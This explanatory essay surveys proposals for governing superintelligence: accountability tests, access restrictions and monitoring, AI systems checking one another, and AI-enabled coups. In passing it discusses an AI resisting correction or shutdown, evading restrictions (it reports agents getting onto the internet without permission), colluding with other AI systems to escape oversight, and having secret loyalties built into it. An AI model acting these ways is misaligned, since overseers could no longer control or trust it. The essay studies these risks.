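Limits on the pace of AI development would give people more time before superintelligence arrives. If it does arrive, and does roughly what its designers intended, people will still have to decide how much authority to give it and how to take that authority back.

People already give authority to others who know more than they do. Few voters could set an interest rate, and few patients could check a diagnosis. They don't have to, because they can rely on other things:

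- **A visible record.** A central bank has a published inflation target, and anyone can compare it with what happened to prices.
- **Rival experts.** A patient can get a second opinion, a higher court can overturn a judge, and legislators have their own economists.
- **The power to dismiss.** Governments can replace central bankers, and medical boards can withdraw a doctor's licence.

Track records, rival experts and the power to dismiss an expert would all help less if the expert were a superintelligence. A track record is most informative when decisions are frequent and results come quickly. A system that made one major decision a year, with a 1 percent chance of disaster each time, would have about a 74 percent chance of a clean record after 30 years. Rival experts help only if they are capable enough to find the mistakes. People can dismiss the system only if they notice that something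 is wrong and the system is unable or unwilling to resist.

### An assumption behind theories of government

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on the assumption, which nobody had needed to state, that the people who govern and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. A citizen may know much less than a minister, but could follow the minister's reasoning with enough time and effort.

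The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Governments must therefore justify their decisions with reasons that citizens can understand and assess, which he called "public reason". A judge's 200-page opinion can meet this standard because a patient reader could follow it. If no human could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, nobody could tell whether its reasons were acceptable.

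Philip Pettit defines freedom as "non-domination", meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's life. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it and can contest what it does. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to overrule it.

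David Estlund argues that expertise doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to force the patient to eat it. Similarly, proof that a superintelligence would make better policy than any parliament wouldn't show that it had a right to govern. This objection applies whatever the size of the gap in ability.

Joseph Raz offers a more permissive standard, under which an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People must be able to judge the authority's record, though they don't have to understand its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI, but doubts that it would still work if the AI were far more intelligent than people. Suppose a superintelligence ran a country's health service. To judge it, people would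 need to estimate how many patients would have died without it, and the best estimate might come from the system itself.

### Rost's six tests

To see where the assumption matters, Rost imagines a fairly modest arrangement in which a single superintelligence has one defined job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers, and people can suspend or end the system's role and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job, so any remaining problems would arise even if researchers had largely solved alignment.

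Rost applies six tests to this arrangement, after trying each on an existing institution.

| Test | Question | Existing example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
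| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Limited scope | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | EU checks on new laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Could the rest of government cope if it failed? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

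In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The company kept the program's workings secret, so the court required warnings about its limitations and said that its estimates could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost calls this kind of secrecy "opacity". It undermines legitimacy, but publishing the method could in principle have fixed it. "Incomprehensibility" is a worse problem for legitimacy, because people could see everything the system did and still not be able to follow it.

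A superintelligence might find a better policy by means people can't understand and still be able to justify it in terms they can, just as people can check many proofs they could never have found. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from thinking that people can't do, but that wouldn't rule out an explanation people could follow. Such an explanation is less likely for decisions whose effects are hard to check, which unfortunately include most political decisions.

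The European Commission at least partly passes the test of non-domination. It is unelected, but member states, the European Parliament and the courts can restrain it. If an institution like this gains too much power, people can narrow its mandate or replace its officials. Rost argues that these remedies don't work when the domination comes from a gap in ability. A legal right to override the system would be of little use if people couldn't tell when to use it or couldn't enforce it.

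The system's success would make its scope hard to limit. Legislatures that saw it do its first job well might give it a second. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because the intervention worked. Many problems overlap, so a system responsible for climate policy would have reasons to get involved in trade. Even if each extension were democratic, people could end up deciding very little for themselves.

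The EU's existing safeguard against this kind of expansion is weak. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a proposed law within eight weeks, the Commission has to review it but may still go ahead. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments.

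The arrangement fails on resilience because everything depends on one system. Rost thinks several systems could reduce this problem, and independent bodies could enforce limits on scope. These safeguards would be difficult to design, but people already know roughly what they should achieve. For legitimacy and non-domination, Rost thinks philosophers would first have to work out what success would mean.

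A superintelligence might or might not be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it. People have sometimes given up great power voluntarily. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator, with full authority for up to six months, and he dealt with the military crisis and resigned in sixteen days. But unlike a superintelligence, he was no more capable than many of the people he governed, and he had to live among them afterwards. A superintelligence might accept correction because its designers gave it that value, or because it concluded that it could govern well only if people trusted it. If it didn't accept correction, engineers would need a constraint that it couldn't escape, and nobody has shown that one is possible.

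### When the checks fail together

Most institutions can do badly on legitimacy, accountability or non-domination without doing badly on the other two. A central bank that explains its decisions poorly still has to answer to legislators, who can change its leadership. Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability between people and an AI system would remove this protection, because all three require people to judge the system independently. If people lost that ability, all three would fail at once. Adding another check would do little good if it depended on the same officials understanding the same evidence, just as adding another safety test does little good if it shares a false assumption with the others.

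Accountability is an awkward case in this argument. Rost classes it as a problem that technical progress might solve, but concedes that this may understate the problem, and also says that it fails together with two that technical progress can't solve. The argument is also weaker against checks that require little understanding. If the system's authority expired every two years, for example, people could end it by declining to renew it, without having to prove misconduct, although that would be hard if they had come to depend on the system.

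Critics could object that the result is circular. The tests come from democratic theory, which requires understandable reasons, so a system that nobody can understand is bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests aren't biased against institutions in general, but the legitimacy test still rules out an incomprehensible governor almost by definition.

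People who judge governments purely by results could reject that test. But they would still need an independent way to measure the results. Rost points out that the superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still captured what people cared about.

### Governing power instead of intelligence

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this discussion should focus on governing power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI, not with people working unaided.

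Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared loss of control into two steps. AI systems would gain more power as they became more capable, and would then use it against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step and try to prevent the second through alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first. Engineers can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and have it stop automatically if it crosses a limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because either reviewers would end up approving everything or a company that required such approval would lose out to less careful rivals.

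Some of these methods would hold up better than the checks Rost considers if AI systems were much more capable than people. A system with no connection to a bank's payments can't move the bank's money, whether or not anyone understands the system. But a very capable system might find a way round its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they got onto the internet without permission. It could also gain power without breaking any restriction, by giving advice. If a finance ministry always follows an AI's budget recommendations, the AI controls the budget even without access to the accounts.

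Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the gap to become that large. They accept that a person adds almost nothing to a chess program, but think few important tasks are like chess. In particular, they predict AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They doubt the evidence on persuasion because the stakes are so low. In one study, people who gave in lost only a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

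Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so people are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they mean trained teams with good data and tools, not unaided brains. They expect both AI and expert teams to end up close to the limit that chance sets on forecasting, so a tie wouldn't refute them, though a large and lasting lead for AI would.

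The two sides may also be using different standards. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence relative to experts using 2010 technology. A system could easily outperform those experts and still be no more capable than today's experts working with AI. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about control even if superintelligence, by that definition, arrived.

They acknowledge that their argument leaves out military AI, where governments may have the strongest reasons to hand decisions to AI quickly. They also say they don't know what would come after the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than it is now but people still direct it. They make a good case for restricting what AI systems can do, which people should try however much smarter than people the systems are. But they don't show that the restrictions would hold against a system that could outthink people who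 had AI to help them.

### AI systems as checks and advisers

If people can't keep up with a superintelligence, perhaps other AI systems can. Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several systems that check one another. Chan and colleagues note that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the others, and that the spread of AI capability might help preserve them. Several superintelligences of similar ability might meet this condition among themselves, even if people could no longer match them.

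Courts already use rivalry between experts in this way. A juror who knows no chemistry can still choose between two chemists if one points out a clear mistake in the other's work. The method works when a mistake is hard to find but easy to recognise. If the jury can't follow either expert's argument, it can only guess or go with the view more experts support. Counting opinions helps little when the experts are AI systems with similar training, since a shared flaw may be why they agree.

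AI systems might also collude. Two systems that both aimed for more freedom from human control could benefit by not reporting each other. Developers could make this harder by building the systems separately, giving them different goals, and rewarding each for reporting misconduct that people could confirm. But even systems that restrained one another wouldn't necessarily serve people, just as medieval barons often kept each other in check without giving their peasants much say.

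Another option is to give people AI systems that act in their interests. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A person's consent would then be poor evidence that a deal was fair. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI "guardian" had approved the deal. The law already gives extra protection to children and to adults with cognitive impairments.

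Institutions could have their own AI advisers, much as legislatures have their own economists. An adviser about as capable as the system under review could find problems that legislators would miss. Legislators would have to trust an adviser they couldn't fully evaluate, but this might be easier than judging every proposal themselves. They could choose an adviser from a different developer, test it on questions with known answers, and compare its advice with that of other systems.

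People couldn't be sure that an adviser that was honest on questions they could check would also be honest on the ones they couldn't. They would also have to choose the adviser before a super-persuader could influence the choice, so an adviser helps most if people set it up early, while the gap between their abilities and AI's is still small. A guardian with a veto is harder to defend because it would make decisions for people as well as inform them, so Estlund's objection would apply to it.

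### Power in a few people's hands

A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still be a disaster for everyone else. This risk is separate from the risk of losing control of AI, and solving alignment could increase it, because a would-be dictator needs systems that reliably follow orders.

In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopted. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI far better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything its opponents had.

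In the past, people who wanted to seize power needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully, so the exact figures mean little, but needing many people does protect against such plots.

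*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that models with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos will let smaller groups cause targeted political disruption. Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. But AI could also help a group keep power. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite.

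Ordinary constitutional remedies are more useful here than against a superintelligence acting alone, because the people who give the orders are subject to law. Legislators could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, have outside experts test systems for hidden loyalties, and bar officials from changing a system's instructions alone. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the US government to get approval from Congress before using AI in certain high-risk ways. It argues that Congress can't foresee every design choice well enough to write rules for it, and shouldn't rely on the executive branch to police itself. These measures would have to be in place before the systems are deployed, because a leader who already had a loyal robot army could ignore a vote in Congress.

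Measures to prevent loss of control over AI can conflict with measures to prevent concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that controlling a dangerous superintelligence seems to call for central control of AI, which gives a few people more power. Making AI widely available spreads power, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse a system or lose control of it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) favours spreading defences across many institutions, for example by improving security for hospitals and power grids, over restricting access to AI. The paper acknowledges that this takes competent everyday policymaking, which the US government has struggled to provide. Stronger defences would be useful under either approach, but they don't settle who should have access to the most capable systems.

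### What planners can settle in advance

Some choices don't depend on predicting how superintelligence will turn out. Bostrom and colleagues look for them by asking how its arrival should change any existing political view. They call this a "vector field" approach. Just as a wind map has an arrow at each location, the approach gives each political position a direction in which it should move. Someone who now gives a goal importance X should give it importance f(X) in new circumstances Y, where the function f depends on Y.

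An extremely rich country, for example, might give everyone on Earth an excellent life by spending 0.1 percent of its income on foreign aid, a share that achieves little when a poor country spends it. Even people who care only slightly about foreigners should then support spending that much. Paying everyone $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion at the 2018 population, several times the world's output, but it would cost only 5 percent of output if the economy grew about 75-fold. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in such a rich world, ensuring that generosity never falls to zero would matter more than raising its average level.

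They group their recommendations under four headings.

| Area | What good policy would provide |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe AI, benefits that arrive reasonably soon, protection against global catastrophe, and little upheaval |
| Allocation | A share for everyone, room for many different values, and no needless reshuffling of wealth and power |
| Population | Protection for digital minds, and limits on how fast people create new ones |
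| Process | Wise and technically informed decisions, the ability to act fast, and rules that can adapt |

The case for sharing the benefits of superintelligence doesn't depend on forecasting what they will be. Everyone alive would bear some of the risk, including people who have never heard of superintelligence, so they all have a fair claim to some of the gains. A government could pass a benefit-sharing law now that would take effect only if its economy grew 20-fold, and the law would cost almost nothing if that never happened.

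Voting rights for digital minds could also cause trouble quickly. In a country with 100 million human voters, a digital citizen whose copies doubled every day would outnumber them in 27 days. Bostrom and colleagues think that a democracy would have to deny some of these minds an equal vote, limit copying, or let people effectively buy votes by paying for copies. It could deny equal votes by making each original share its single vote with its copies. Legislators could adopt that rule before deciding whether digital minds should vote at all, because it requires only that copying not create extra votes.

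The recommendations are much less helpful when they conflict. Preventing a global catastrophe might require an authority strong enough to suppress a dangerous technology everywhere, and such an authority would be very hard to contest. Fast decisions also leave less time for objections. Bostrom and colleagues say which way policy should move but not how far, and leave the design of specific policies to later work. Planners could use their list to reject a proposal that gave nothing to people outside the country that built the superintelligence, but not to decide how much public control to give up for a faster response.
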